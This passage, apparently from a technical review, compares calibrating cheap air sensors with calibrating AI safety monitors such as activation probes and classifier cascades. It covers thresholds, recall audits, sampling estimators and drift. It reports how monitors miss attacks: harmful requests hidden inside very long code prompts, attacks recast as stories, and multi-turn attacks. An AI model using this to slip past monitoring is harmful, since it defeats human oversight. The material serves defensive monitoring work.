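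The first monitor in a cascade can have a much lower threshold than one that works alone, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refused answer. Of every million exchanges, the probe sends about 55,000 to the second check, and the full system flags 500. At five minutes each, a person could read all 500 in about 42 hours.

A low threshold is also necessary, because the reviewer sees only what the monitor flags. If the monitor sends 95% of attacks to the reviewer and the reviewer recognises 95% of those, together they catch about 90%. A perfect reviewer would raise this only to 95%.

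A second check adds little if it repeats the mistakes of the first. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges from people they had asked to break through the safeguards. The probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with one text classifier's also stopped more attacks than averaging the two text classifiers' scores, although the probe uses far less compute. The production system therefore keeps the probe's score when it escalates an exchange, weighting it 0.55 and the classifier's score 0.45. The team chose the experiment's weights using the same attacks it tested on, which somewhat inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well.

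The cascades were not measurably less protective than the single classifier. Testers looked for attacks that would get detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. They found two such attacks in 226,000 attempts against the single classifier, five in 569,000 against the first cascade and one in 198,000 against the production system. These counts are too small to show that the production system is safer than the other two.

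### Routing with a guaranteed error rate

Developers often set a cascade's thresholds by trying them on test data. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from an error rate the user will accept. It sends each item to a fast model, a slow model or a person, using two thresholds on a score of how uncertain the item's label is.

To set the thresholds, the developer runs both models on a calibration set and has people label a random part of it. For every possible pair of thresholds, the method estimates the error rate and adds a margin for sampling error. It then picks the cheapest pair for which the estimate plus the margin stays within the limit. On a set of mathematics problems, this cut the cost of labelling by 78.51% compared with having human experts label everything, with errors below 5%.

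The guarantee covers the average error, so it is weak for rare harms. If 2.5% of items are harmful, a program that labels everything harmless is wrong 2.5% of the time and meets a 5% limit without any reviews. A developer could count each missed harm as, say, 1,000 ordinary errors. But the error estimate would then depend on the few harmful items in the calibration set, and the safety margin would be so wide that the method would send most items to human reviewers.

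*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, Conformal Labeling, that limits a different quantity, the expected share of wrong labels among those the system accepts without review. The method compares the model's confidence on each new item with its confidence on calibration items it got wrong. Suppose the model made 99 mistakes in the calibration set and was more confident in only two of them than it is about the new item. Such confidence would be unusual for a mistake, so the method gives the item a p-value of between 2% and 3%. A standard procedure for running many tests at once then sets how small a p-value must be for the system to accept the label. On hard mathematics problems with a 5% target, 4.72% of the accepted labels were wrong, compared with 11.32% for a competing method.

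Here, too, the limit is easy to meet because harms are rare. In the earlier example of a million interactions, the monitor misses 10 harmful items among the 989,911 it leaves unflagged, so 99.999% of its "harmless" labels are right. That figure would hardly change if the monitor missed all 100 harmful items. The method would be more useful for picking out flags reliable enough to act on without review, though there might be very few of these, since 99 in 100 flags are false.

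Both guarantees hold only if the calibration items come from the same distribution as the items the system will later label. This assumption failed in Gao's test of monitors for planted instructions, where new user tasks raised the false-positive rate to about twice its limit. Both methods also assume the reviewer's label is correct.

### Why reviewing flags cannot measure recall

In the example, 100 of the million interactions are harmful and the monitor flags 10,089 items, of which 90 are harmful. A developer who reviews a random 2,000 of the flagged items will find about 18 harmful ones and can estimate the monitor's precision at 0.9%.

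These reviews contain no information about recall. They would look the same whether the monitor had missed 10 harmful items or 10,000. If the developer calculated recall from the reviewed items alone, the answer would always be 100%, because the monitor flagged every one of them. Medical researchers call this error *verification bias*. It arises when a study gives the definitive test only to patients who screened positive, so it never counts the sick people the screening missed.

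The remedy is to review some unflagged items too, but a random sample of them provides very little information about recall when harm is rare. Suppose the developer reviews 3,000 unflagged items and finds nothing harmful. If a share q of the unflagged items were harmful, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^3000, which falls to 5% when q is 0.1%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that q is no more than 0.1%. In general, the upper limit after n clean reviews is about 3/n, which is known as the "rule of three". But 0.1% of the 989,911 unflagged items is about 990 missed harms. With 90 harmful items caught, recall could be anything from 8% to 100%.

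If one of the 3,000 items turned out to be harmful, it would stand for 330 others like it, and estimated recall would drop to 21%. With ten misses in the traffic, this happens in about 3% of audits, and the estimate is 100% in the other 97%. No single audit of this size can give an estimate close to the true recall of 90%.

To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%, the developer would need about 120,000 reviews with no misses found, or roughly 10,000 hours of reading. If recall is in fact 90%, with ten misses, a sample of that size has only about a 27% chance of containing none of them. The audit would therefore usually fail to show that recall is above the 80% threshold.

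Researchers who measure web security flaws have the same difficulty. *You Get What You Sample* (2026) grouped flaws by how many websites they affected, from a few hundred to well over 100,000, and repeatedly estimated their frequency from random samples. The method worked for both rare and common flaws, but estimates for rare flaws needed much more data to stabilize.

### Looking where misses are likely

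The monitor's scores can help the developer find attacks that the monitor missed, because a missed attack may still score higher than most harmless traffic. In *stratified sampling*, the developer divides items into groups, for instance by score, and reviews a larger share of some groups than of others. Each reviewed item is then weighted by the number of items it represents, so a harmful item counts as five if the developer reviewed one in five items from its group, and as a thousand if the developer reviewed one in a thousand.

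A common rule, Neyman allocation, gives more reviews to groups that are large or varied. The documentation of GLIDE, a software library for this kind of estimate, states it as

reviews for a group = budget × (N × s) / (sum of N × s over all groups)

where N is the number of items in the group and s is the standard deviation of the monitor's labels within it. Take 900,000 low-scoring items with a standard deviation of 0.01 and 100,000 high-scoring ones with a standard deviation of 0.2. Of 1,000 reviews, 310 go to the low-scoring group and 690 to the high-scoring one, instead of 900 and 100 in proportion to size. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026), which presents the library, also describes a version that takes the prices of the monitor and the reviewer into account.

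The rule is weak for this purpose because it measures variety by the monitor's labels. If the monitor gives a whole class of attacks very low scores, the low-scoring group looks uniform and receives few reviews.

Stratifying can tell the developer more about attacks that the monitor narrowly missed, but less about those it missed completely. Suppose that 8 of the 10 misses in the example are among the top-scoring 1% of unflagged items, a group of about 9,900. If the developer spends 2,000 of the 3,000 reviews there, they will find one or two misses on average, compared with 0.03 if they spread all 3,000 evenly. The other 1,000 reviews cover the remaining 980,000 items and will probably find nothing. By the rule of three, there could still be up to about 2,900 misses among those items, compared with 990 for the even sample.

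Pinterest, the image-sharing service, uses a smoother version of this idea to estimate what share of views go to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. It draws posts at random, with a chance proportional to

number of views × (risk score + a small constant)

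and weights each drawn post by one divided by its chance of selection. The constant ensures that even a post with a very low score can be drawn. A language model then judges the sampled posts, and people check some of its judgements. With the same number of labels, the samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as samples that ignored the risk score.

Favoring high-scoring posts too strongly when choosing what to review makes the estimate less precise. In a simulation with 10,000 labels, where 0.5% of posts broke the rules, sampling by the unmodified score made the confidence interval about 46% narrower than ignoring the score. Squaring the score narrowed the interval by roughly a further 15%, but raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as with the unmodified score. When sampling is that uneven, the few low-scoring posts that happen to be drawn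 carry very large weights, so the estimate varies widely depending on which ones they are.

Degrading the monitor's risk scores in the simulation made Pinterest's estimates less precise but left them nearly unbiased. The bias stayed below 0.3% of the true value, while the intervals widened by 27% and then 63%. The weights depend only on each post's known chance of selection, so they remain correct even if the scores are poor.

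Air researchers usually have to use the stations that exist, so Barkjohn and colleagues could only reduce Iowa's excessive share of their data after it was collected. An AI developer can draw any item at random and record its chance of selection. If the developer also records whether the monitor flagged each item, the same sample can be used to estimate recall. But Pinterest uses 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day for each of three policy areas. In the million-interaction example, even an elevenfold gain would raise the expected number of misses found in 3,000 reviews of unflagged items from 0.03 to only 0.33.

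### Planting known cases

The developer can also plant harmful test cases in the traffic and count how many the monitor flags. Nobody needs to find or review these cases, since the developer already knows they are harmful. One hundred planted cases give a far tighter estimate of recall than 100,000 random reviews. If the cases pass through the whole cascade, they also test whether reviewers recognise the harmful cases that reach them.

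The estimate applies only to the kinds of attack the developer thought to plant. Suppose the monitor catches 95% of attacks like the planted ones but 20% of a newer kind. If half of real attacks are of the newer kind, true recall is about 58%, although the test gives 95%. To avoid a similar mistake, Dobi and colleagues measure their language model's labeling errors on random draws from the same sampling scheme, because examples chosen for convenience can give misleading error rates.

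Cunningham and colleagues' evidence about recall also comes from attacks that testers wrote, since the production traffic showed only how often the system raised a flag. Planted cases measure recall precisely for known attacks, and random audits complement them by covering misses of any kind. An audit of 3,000 unflagged items that finds no misses rules out more than about 990 misses in total. That limit is loose, but the audit would reveal a very large group of misses that nobody had imagined.

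### Adding the monitor's average to a random sample

Reviews can also estimate how common harm is across all traffic. The simplest way is to review a random sample and take the average, counting a harmful item as 1 and a harmless one as 0. *Prediction-powered inference* adds the monitor's verdicts on everything else:

estimated rate = monitor's average over all items + average of (reviewer − monitor) on the random sample

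The monitor's average covers all the traffic but includes its errors, and the other term estimates how large those errors are. The monitor's average in a random sample is expected to equal its average over all the traffic, so the monitor's contribution cancels out, leaving the average that the reviewer would have found by reading everything. This holds however bad the monitor is. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *No Free Lunch* that survey statisticians already knew the formula as the "difference estimator".

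The precision of the estimate depends on the quality of the monitor. Suppose 2.5% of items are harmful, and the developer reviews 1,000 at random and finds 25 harmful ones. An estimate from the reviews alone has a standard error of √(0.025 × 0.975 / 1,000), or 0.49 percentage points.

Now suppose the monitor raised 10 false flags among the 1,000 items and missed 3 harmful ones. The difference between reviewer and monitor is −1 for ten items, +1 for three and 0 for the rest, so its average is −0.007. If the monitor flags 3.2% of all traffic, the estimate is 3.2% − 0.7% = 2.5%. The variance of the difference is 0.013 − 0.007², or about 0.01295, so the standard error is √(0.01295 / 1,000), or 0.36 points. A worse monitor that raised 22 false flags and missed 7 harmful items would give a standard error of 0.54 points, which is larger than the standard error from ignoring the monitor.

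For rare harms, the method helps roughly when the monitor makes fewer errors than there are harmful items. With 25 harmful items, the better monitor made 13 errors and the worse one made 29.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this problem by giving the monitor a weight, λ:

estimated rate = reviewer's average on the sample + λ × (monitor's average over all items − monitor's average on the sample)

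With λ at 1, this is the original formula, and with λ at 0 it ignores the monitor. The best value is

λ = Cov(reviewer, monitor) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(monitor))

where n is the number of reviews, N is the number of other items, Var is the variance of the monitor's verdicts and Cov is their covariance with the reviewer's, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together.

| | Better monitor | Worse monitor |
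|---|---|---|
| False flags / misses in 1,000 reviews | 10 / 3 | 22 / 7 |
| Standard error, reviews alone | 0.49 points | 0.49 points |
| Standard error, λ = 1 | 0.36 points | 0.54 points |
| Best λ | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Standard error, best λ | 0.31 points | 0.41 points |

With the best weight, even the worse monitor makes the 1,000 reviews as informative as about 1,450 reviews without a monitor. The better monitor raises that to about 2,500.

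Angelopoulos and colleagues say their intervals always improve on those from labels alone, but they proved this only for large samples. In small samples, the developer has to estimate λ from the same few reviews, and an error in λ adds noise. Mani and colleagues found that, if the data follow a bell curve, the method helps only when the correlation between monitor and reviewer exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of reviews. That threshold is 0.24 for 20 reviews and 0.03 for 1,000.

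Using the same reviews to choose λ and to calculate the margin of error also makes the margin too small. In a test on protein data with 20 labels, the resulting intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time, less often than intervals from the labels alone. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the reviews in two and using each half to set λ for the other. This makes the margin of error more accurate, but the monitor must correlate somewhat more strongly with the reviews before it helps.

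Prediction-powered inference barely improves the estimate when harm is as rare as in the million-interaction example. The monitor makes 10,009 errors for 100 harmful items, and with λ at 1 the standard error would be about ten times that of the reviews alone. The best λ, about 0.009, reduces the standard error by less than 1%. A random sample of 1,000 reviews would also contain a harmful item only about one time in ten, so the developer would usually have no data from which to estimate λ. The method is better suited to moderately common problems, such as rude or unhelpful answers, than to very rare ones.

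### Random or targeted reviews

Basic prediction-powered inference gives every item the same chance of review. One possible improvement is to review items more often when the monitor's output is uncertain, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling, as Pinterest does with risk scores. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed.

Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, compared uncertainty-based and even sampling on ratings of politeness, wine reviews, a survey about politicians and one artificial dataset. Purely even sampling gave intervals about as narrow as those from an earlier scheme that mixed the two equally, and sometimes slightly narrower. The paper also proves that if the chance of review cannot depend on the item, the best policy is to review at the highest constant rate the budget allows. The proof does not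 cover rules that base the chance of review on the item, as Pinterest's does, and none of the real datasets involved rare events.

In a simulation in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026), the uncertainty-based rule also did best when mixed with a larger share of even sampling. The median weights were 0.25 for the rule and 0.75 for even sampling. The paper's own rule for choosing items did not need this mixing. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues report in *Prediction--Powered Active Testing* that, for models that predict numbers, their targeted method consistently estimated error more precisely than random sampling did.

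These results are compatible because the gain depends on how unevenly the monitor's errors are spread. If the typical error is the same for every item, targeting reviews doesn't help. If it is 0.5 for 1% of items and 0.01 for the other 99%, the ideal plan reviews each item in proportion to its typical error, which sends about a third of the reviews to that 1%. Even sampling would need about twelve times as many reviews to get an estimate with the same variance. Rare harms are more like this second case, provided that most of them have raised scores. Since the developer can't be sure of that, some of the budget has to go to items that the monitor scores as safe.

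### Confirmed harms as training examples

Every harmful item that a reviewer confirms can also help train the next version of the monitor. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested how few positive examples a probe needs. They trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from language models, using 1 to 150 positive examples. For negative examples, they used either an equal number or all that were available (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty).

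With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall rose by 9 percentage points for spam and 3 for dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC almost disappeared. Harmless items are easy to collect, so it makes sense to use many of them while confirmed harms are scarce.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write imitations of the real spam. Doubling the number of positives with imitations helped about as much as doubling it with real spam. Using enough imitations to multiply the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes learned the imitations' style. These results may be too optimistic for unfamiliar attacks, because spam is an easy concept for a language model and probes trained with many negatives were slightly worse at catching spam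 in text messages, which they had not seen in training.

A developer who has confirmed only ten harmful items must also decide how to divide them between training and testing. Tyagi and Heimersheim set aside no positive examples for tuning their probes, reasoning that nobody with so few could spare any. They could still test the probes properly because both datasets contained many other labelled examples, which a developer watching for a rare harm would not have.

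## Does a calibration made in one setting hold in another?

Calibration requires a reference, and most places where cheap instruments are used don't have one. An air agency fits its correction at the few sites with a reference station, then applies it to sensors at schools and homes. A developer fits a monitor and its threshold to reviewed items, then runs the monitor on new users with new tasks. Both assume that the cheap instrument's errors follow the same pattern in the new setting.

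### Two winter weeks in Denver

deSouza, Kahn and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrating networks of low-cost air quality sensors*, tested this assumption on the sensors at Denver's schools. The network had 24 sensors from January to September 2021, and seven of them stood beside reference instruments at five sites. The team fitted 21 formulas, from a straight line to machine learning models, to four selections of the data: all nine months, each week separately, two weeks in January, and two weeks in January plus two in May. Five of the formulas were also tuned in a second way on the full record, which made 89 corrections in all.

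The paper describes the January period as two weeks but gives the dates as 1–4 January. This is probably a misprint for 1–14 January, since the spring period is 1–14 May.

Without correction, the sensors' RMSE was 6.47 micrograms per cubic metre. The table gives the RMSE over all nine months after correction.

| Correction | Fitted on two winter weeks | Two weeks each of winter and spring | All nine months |
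|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.49 | 3.42 | 3.42 |
| Humidity, temperature and their product added | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.26 |
| Regression with 15 slopes | 32.95 | 6.75 | 3.12 |
| Random forest (an average of many decision trees) | 3.93 | 3.82 | 1.71 |

A straight line fitted on two winter weeks removed almost half the error, and fitting it on nine months of data hardly improved it. The most complex regression has a slope for the raw reading, humidity, temperature, dew point and every product of these. Fitted on the same two weeks, it was five times worse than no correction.

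The January data showed no sign of this. Over the winter weeks, the complex regression had a lower RMSE (2.81) than a straight line with one humidity term (3.11). Two weeks at four or five sites provide over a thousand hourly pairs for fitting 16 coefficients, but all the pairs came from one short spell of winter weather. Because dew point depends on temperature and humidity, the terms also overlap, so very different sets of coefficients can fit the January data about equally well but give very different estimates in July.

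The product terms make this worse. Suppose one term multiplies temperature by dew point, and an error in its slope shifts the corrected value by 0.2 micrograms when the temperature is 5°C and the dew point 2°C. At 25°C and 10°C the product is 25 times as large, so the same error shifts the value by 5 micrograms. The random forest failed less badly because its output is always an average of reference values from its training data. This prevents absurdly high outputs, but it also means the forest underestimates smoke concentrations above the highest reference value in that data.

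Adding two weeks in May reduced the complex regression's error to about a fifth of its earlier value, because the data now covered warmer weather. But two short periods in different seasons are still a poor sample of nine months. The regression remained slightly worse than no correction, and the RMSE of another flexible model, a small neural network, rose from 3.55 to 4.73.

### Leaving out a whole site or source

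To test whether a correction works in a new place, deSouza and colleagues held out each of the five reference sites in turn, fitted the formulas on the other four and applied them to the one left out. Barkjohn and colleagues had done the same with whole states.

The random forest's RMSE of 1.71 is half that of the straight line, but it was measured on the same sites and months used to train the forest. When the team tested models at sites left out of the fitting, some complex models fitted on all nine months still did better on average than simple ones, but the differences were not statistically significant. Five sites are too few to detect a modest gain. When fitted on the winter data alone, several complex models did worse at the left-out sites than no correction.

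Even this test covers only places that have a reference station. The air at Denver's stations was generally more humid than at the other sensors, so a formula could pass at all five sites and still be wrong at a dry school. The choice of correction also affected which sensor ranked as most polluted. In a typical hour, four or five different sensors could rank first, depending on which of the 89 corrections was used. With daily averages, two or three could.

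The equivalent for an AI monitor is to leave a whole source of data out of training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this with linear probes that detect malicious prompts, using 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, where every dataset contributes to both training and testing, a probe on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When each dataset was left out of training in turn, the AUROC fell to 0.912. The chance that a random harmless prompt outscores a random attack therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across the four models tested in full, AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

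Probes can do well in ordinary cross-validation by recognising the dataset. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text, such as emails from the energy company Enron. A probe that learns what an Enron email looks like can label it harmless without learning anything about attacks. Fomin trained a separate classifier on the language model's activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was up to 96.6% accurate. Datasets that mix attacks with harmless prompts also had large gaps, so single-label datasets are only part of the problem. Reweighting the examples and removing the directions in the activations that identify a dataset did not close the gap.

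The figure of 0.912 reflects two kinds of failure. A dataset with only attacks has no AUROC of its own, so Fomin pooled the scores from all the left-out datasets. The pooled AUROC can fall because the probe ranks prompts wrongly within a dataset or because its scores run higher on some datasets than on others. The second failure can make a threshold unreliable even when the ranking within each dataset is good.

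### One threshold, several kinds of traffic

Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured how far a fixed threshold shifts. They built the Iris Cyber Probe at Reflection AI to detect hacking requests and assistance from the activations of the company's Beam model. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a memory from token to token, so its score at each token also depends on earlier tokens.

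The team set the thresholds on 3,846 harmless validation traces, each the full record of an agent's session. One threshold flagged at most 1% of these traces and the other at most 5%. It then applied both thresholds unchanged to other harmless traffic.

| Harmless traffic | Items | Flagged at the 1% setting | Flagged at the 5% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test traces from the same sources | 3,454 | 0.98% | 5.44% |
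| Ordinary coding sessions | 3,217 | 0.09% | 0.56% |
| Short security questions | 750 | 2.00% | 5.73% |

On new traces from the same sources, the 1% and 5% settings both came close to their target false-positive rates. On ordinary coding sessions, the rate was about a tenth of the target, probably because the validation traces included many harmless requests that resembled hacking. This saves reviewers' time, but the threshold is higher than a service that handles only ordinary coding needs, and a lower one might catch more harm. On short security questions, the 1% setting flagged twice its target, or 15 questions where 7 or 8 would be expected, which is unlikely to be chance. The 5% setting flagged 5.73%, which is within sampling error of its target.

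The 5.44% is an average of very different rates. At the 5% setting, the probe flagged 2.5% of the harmless traces that Reflection AI had generated with its own automated attacker, 6.9% of those from real deployments, and 9.6% and 19.3% of those from two outside suppliers. The last figure is uncertain because that supplier's set had only 57 harmless traces, of which the probe flagged 11. With the same probe and threshold, a company whose traffic resembled the deployment traces would have nearly three times the false alarm rate of one whose traffic resembled the traces Reflection AI generated.

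Different monitors also shift by different amounts. Alfano and colleagues calibrated Kimi K3, a large language model prompted to act as a monitor, on the same validation traces as the probe. On the short security questions, Kimi K3's 1% setting flagged 0.13% of harmless items, and the probe's 1% setting flagged 2.00%. The probe also caught more harmful requests at that setting, 68% compared with 58%, but it raised about 15 times as many false alarms, so the comparison is not fair.

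### Prompts a thousand times longer

Kramár and colleagues chose test sets for the Gemini probes that all differed from the data used for training and for setting thresholds. They took the harmless training traffic from one Google product and the harmless test traffic from another. They set the thresholds on everyday non-coding requests and tested on coding requests. Other test sets contained harmless security questions, conversations that turn malicious over several turns, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards), and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

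Prompt length caused the worst failures. Most of the probes were trained only on shorter prompts, but the long harmless test prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens, most of them computer code. The long attacks hid a harmful request at the start, at the end or between blocks of code.

| How the probe combines its token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short coding requests flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged |
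|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average (linear probe) | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average, with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Sum of 20 peak scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |
| Highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in a long prompt because it averages token scores over the whole prompt. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +5, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags any average above zero. A 100-token request in a 200-token prompt gives an average of +2. The same request in a 900,000-token prompt gives −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for a prompt with no attack.

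Using peak scores solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless token in a million scores very high, and tokens are independent, 0.02% of 200-token prompts contain such a token, compared with 59% of 900,000-token prompts. Averaging over each window of ten neighbouring tokens and taking the highest average avoids both problems, because an attack fills a whole window, while a stray high score is averaged with its neighbours.

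Prompt length is the counterpart of humidity here. Kramár and colleagues could deal with it by training on long prompts, which multiplied the cost of training by 22, or by choosing a type of probe whose response depends less on length. The probe in the last row of the table was trained without any long prompts.

Other changes were harder to correct for. The same probe missed 42% of the attacks rewritten as stories and 26% of those spread over several turns, even though its training data included such conversations. No probe was best on every test set, and the paper concludes that broad generalisation requires both a suitable architecture and varied training data.

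### When only the base rate changes

A developer can correct exactly for a change in the base rate, such as the move from half-harmful calibration data to traffic where harm is rare. The correction is simplest in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is a probability. By Bayes' rule,

log-odds of harm = log(share of harmful items with this score / share of harmless items with this score) + log(base rate / (1 − base rate))

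The first term describes what the score reveals about the item, and the second depends only on how common harm is. If the base rate changes and nothing else does, the first term stays the same, so

new log-odds = old log-odds − log(old rate / (1 − old rate)) + log(new rate / (1 − new rate))

If a monitor was calibrated at a base rate of 50%, a score of 0.5 and the old base rate both have log-odds of 0. The log-odds of a new base rate of 1% are log(0.01 / 0.99), or −4.6, so the score's new log-odds are also −4.6, which is a probability of 1%. A score of 0.9 becomes 8%, and a score of 0.99 becomes 50%. A developer who wants to flag only items that are more likely harmful than not therefore has to raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.99 on the old scale.

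The correction adds the same constant to every item's log-odds, so it doesn't change their ranking. In Platt scaling, it changes only the constant B. A developer who knows the new base rate can make the correction without new reviews, but the base rate of a rare harm is often unknown. If the true rate is 0.1% and the developer assumes 1%, the corrected odds are about ten times too high.

The formula is valid if the old scores were accurate probabilities at the old base rate and if harmful and harmless items each get the same distribution of scores as before. When the base rate changes but these distributions don't, statisticians call the change *label shift*. A developer can partly check for it, because the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold should stay the same when only the base rate changes. The Iris probe fails this check. Its false-positive rate was 5.44% on one kind of harmless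 traffic and 0.56% on another, a difference that no adjustment for the base rate can account for.

Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, studied pure label shift by resampling five labelled text datasets so that only the mix of classes changed. They measured calibration error by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. Under the new mixes, calibration error grew more with temperature scaling fitted on the original mix than with the raw scores in 31 of 35 combinations of model and dataset. Temperature scaling could still end up with the lower error, since its error was often lower to begin with.

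One temperature may not be enough if the mix of classes changes. Suppose a model is always 80% confident, and is right 90% of the time on one class and 70% on another. With equal numbers of each, it is right 80% of the time and appears perfectly calibrated. If the second class grows to 90% of the items, accuracy falls to 72% but the model's confidence stays at 80%.

The developer can also estimate the base rates without labels. The developer assumes a set of rates, corrects every probability with them, takes the average of the corrected probabilities as the new rates, and repeats until the rates stop changing. On a hate speech dataset, this lowered the calibration error of Jev, a commercial model, from 27.1 to 25.4 percentage points. Adding a correction fitted to labelled examples, with a temperature and a separate constant for each class, lowered it to 7.1. Most of that improvement came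 from fixing errors that Jev had before the base rates changed, and a base-rate correction cannot fix those errors.

### A good ranking with a useless threshold

The base rate and the scores often change together. Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, trained a probe to tell whether a video model has already seen the evidence it needs to answer a question. In the training data, 69% of clips contained the evidence. The team then applied the probe unchanged to another benchmark, where 13% of clips contained it.

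The probe still ranked the new clips fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.748 compared with 0.832 for a probe trained on the new benchmark. But its original threshold did not work on the new data, where it called 99.3% of the clips ready and had an accuracy of 13.8%. The best threshold for the new data would have given an accuracy of 86.8%.

The change in base rate cannot fully explain the failure, although Ben-Ami and colleagues attribute the benefit of a new threshold to it. Clips with the evidence score higher on average, so the average score should have fallen when they became rarer. Instead, it was 0.94 on the new benchmark, whereas a probe of this type averages no more than about 0.69 on training data like these. The clips without evidence must have been scoring higher than before, so the formula for label shift would not have corrected the probabilities.

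Choosing a new threshold from eight labelled videos greatly reduced false alarms and raised accuracy to 86.5%, but a program that called every clip "not ready" would have scored 86.9%. The ranking was still useful for choosing which clips to rely on. In five other tests, where the base rate had not shifted, the old threshold was within a percentage point of the best one on average. Choosing a new one from eight videos made accuracy worse in those tests, because so few labels add noise and there was little error to correct.

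### Simple corrections and flexible ones

The Denver results favour simple corrections when the calibration data cover a narrow range of conditions. A straight line fitted in January still worked in July because more particles scatter more light in any season. But a simple model carries over only when the relation it assumes also holds in the new setting. The linear probe, the simplest of the Gemini probes, missed 99% of the long attacks because its average depends on the length of the prompt.

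Flexible models can do better if their data are broad enough. Alfano and colleagues found that a probe with memory did about as well as one without it with 10,000 labelled passages, but was clearly better at locating harm within a session with about a million.

The variety of the data mattered as well as the amount. The team trained the Iris probe on about 320,000 passages, either all from the synthetic attacks or from a mixture of synthetic, deployment and supplier data. They scored it with a version of AUROC that counts only false-positive rates below 10%, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mixture raised the score on deployment and supplier data from 0.70 to 0.84, and lowered it on synthetic data only from 0.94 to 0.93. The probe without a memory improved nearly as much, from 0.65 to 0.77, so most of the benefit came from the broader data rather than the more flexible model.

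Data can also be broad in one respect, such as the months it covers, and narrow in another, such as the range of its readings. In Denver, the regression with 15 slopes was safe when fitted on nine months of hourly averages. But it had an RMSE of 41.8 when applied to single-minute readings, which vary much more widely, compared with 16.4 for no correction. A developer who calibrates a monitor on whole sessions and then applies it to single messages takes a similar risk.

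A developer should therefore prefer a flexible model only if it beats a simple one on sources left out of the fitting entirely, and should add new sources before adding complexity. The threshold needs rechecking in each new setting, which by Gao's rule takes only a few hundred harmless items for a 1% limit on false alarms. Checking recall takes far more work because it requires items already known to be harmful. The Iris probe caught 95% of the harmful requests in its own test traces but only 79% of short harmful requests at the same threshold, and measuring that drop took 1,000 known harmful requests.

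## What makes a calibrated monitor drift, and how is it corrected?

A calibration can also fail because the instrument changes, even if the setting stays the same. Air sensors mostly change gradually, but a probe's scores can change suddenly when the developer updates the language model.

### Why air sensors drift

Electrochemical sensors, which produce a voltage when a gas reacts inside them, wear out with age. Gäbel and Hertig note that the manufacturer Alphasense gives a two-year warranty on one widely used nitrogen dioxide sensor, but that other researchers found signs of failure after 200 days. They also cite a team that calibrated such sensors over six months, applied the same corrections at the same site a year and a half later, and found the corrected readings clearly less accurate. Optical particle sensors age more slowly, but dust can settle inside them and change how much scattered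 light reaches the detector.

A sensor's errors also change with the seasons. In Augsburg, the nitrogen dioxide and carbon monoxide sensors tracked the reference poorly all summer, when concentrations were low and the air was hot. They didn't meet EPA's target for R² until September. Sunshine also heated the sensor boxes, which distorted the temperature readings used for the correction. Unlike the effects of ageing, these seasonal errors can reverse when the weather does.

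Other gases can also interfere. Alphasense's ozone sensor responds to nitrogen dioxide as well as ozone, so Gäbel and Hertig put a nitrogen dioxide sensor next to it and fed both signals into the ozone correction. The corrected ozone values can therefore drift as the nitrogen dioxide sensor ages, even if the ozone sensor is fine.

### Offset and sensitivity

In the simplest case, a sensor's output follows

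reading = offset + sensitivity × true concentration

A perfect sensor has an offset of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. If the offset drifts to 5 parts per billion (ppb), the sensor shows 25 when the true concentration is 20, and 85 when it is 80. If the sensitivity falls to 0.8 instead, the sensor shows 16 and 64. The offset error is always 5 ppb, but the sensitivity error grows with the concentration, so it is largest on the days when people most need a warning.

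One comparison with a reference can't show whether a sensor's offset or its sensitivity has drifted. A reading of 25 when the true concentration is 20 could mean an offset of 5 or a sensitivity of 1.25. If an engineer subtracts 5 from the readings of a sensor whose sensitivity is really 1.25, the corrected reading will be 95 when the true concentration is 80. The engineer therefore needs comparisons at both low and high concentrations, and a week of clean air provides only the low ones. Correlation with the reference can't distinguish the two errors either, because it is perfect in all of these examples.

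### A year of recalibration in Augsburg

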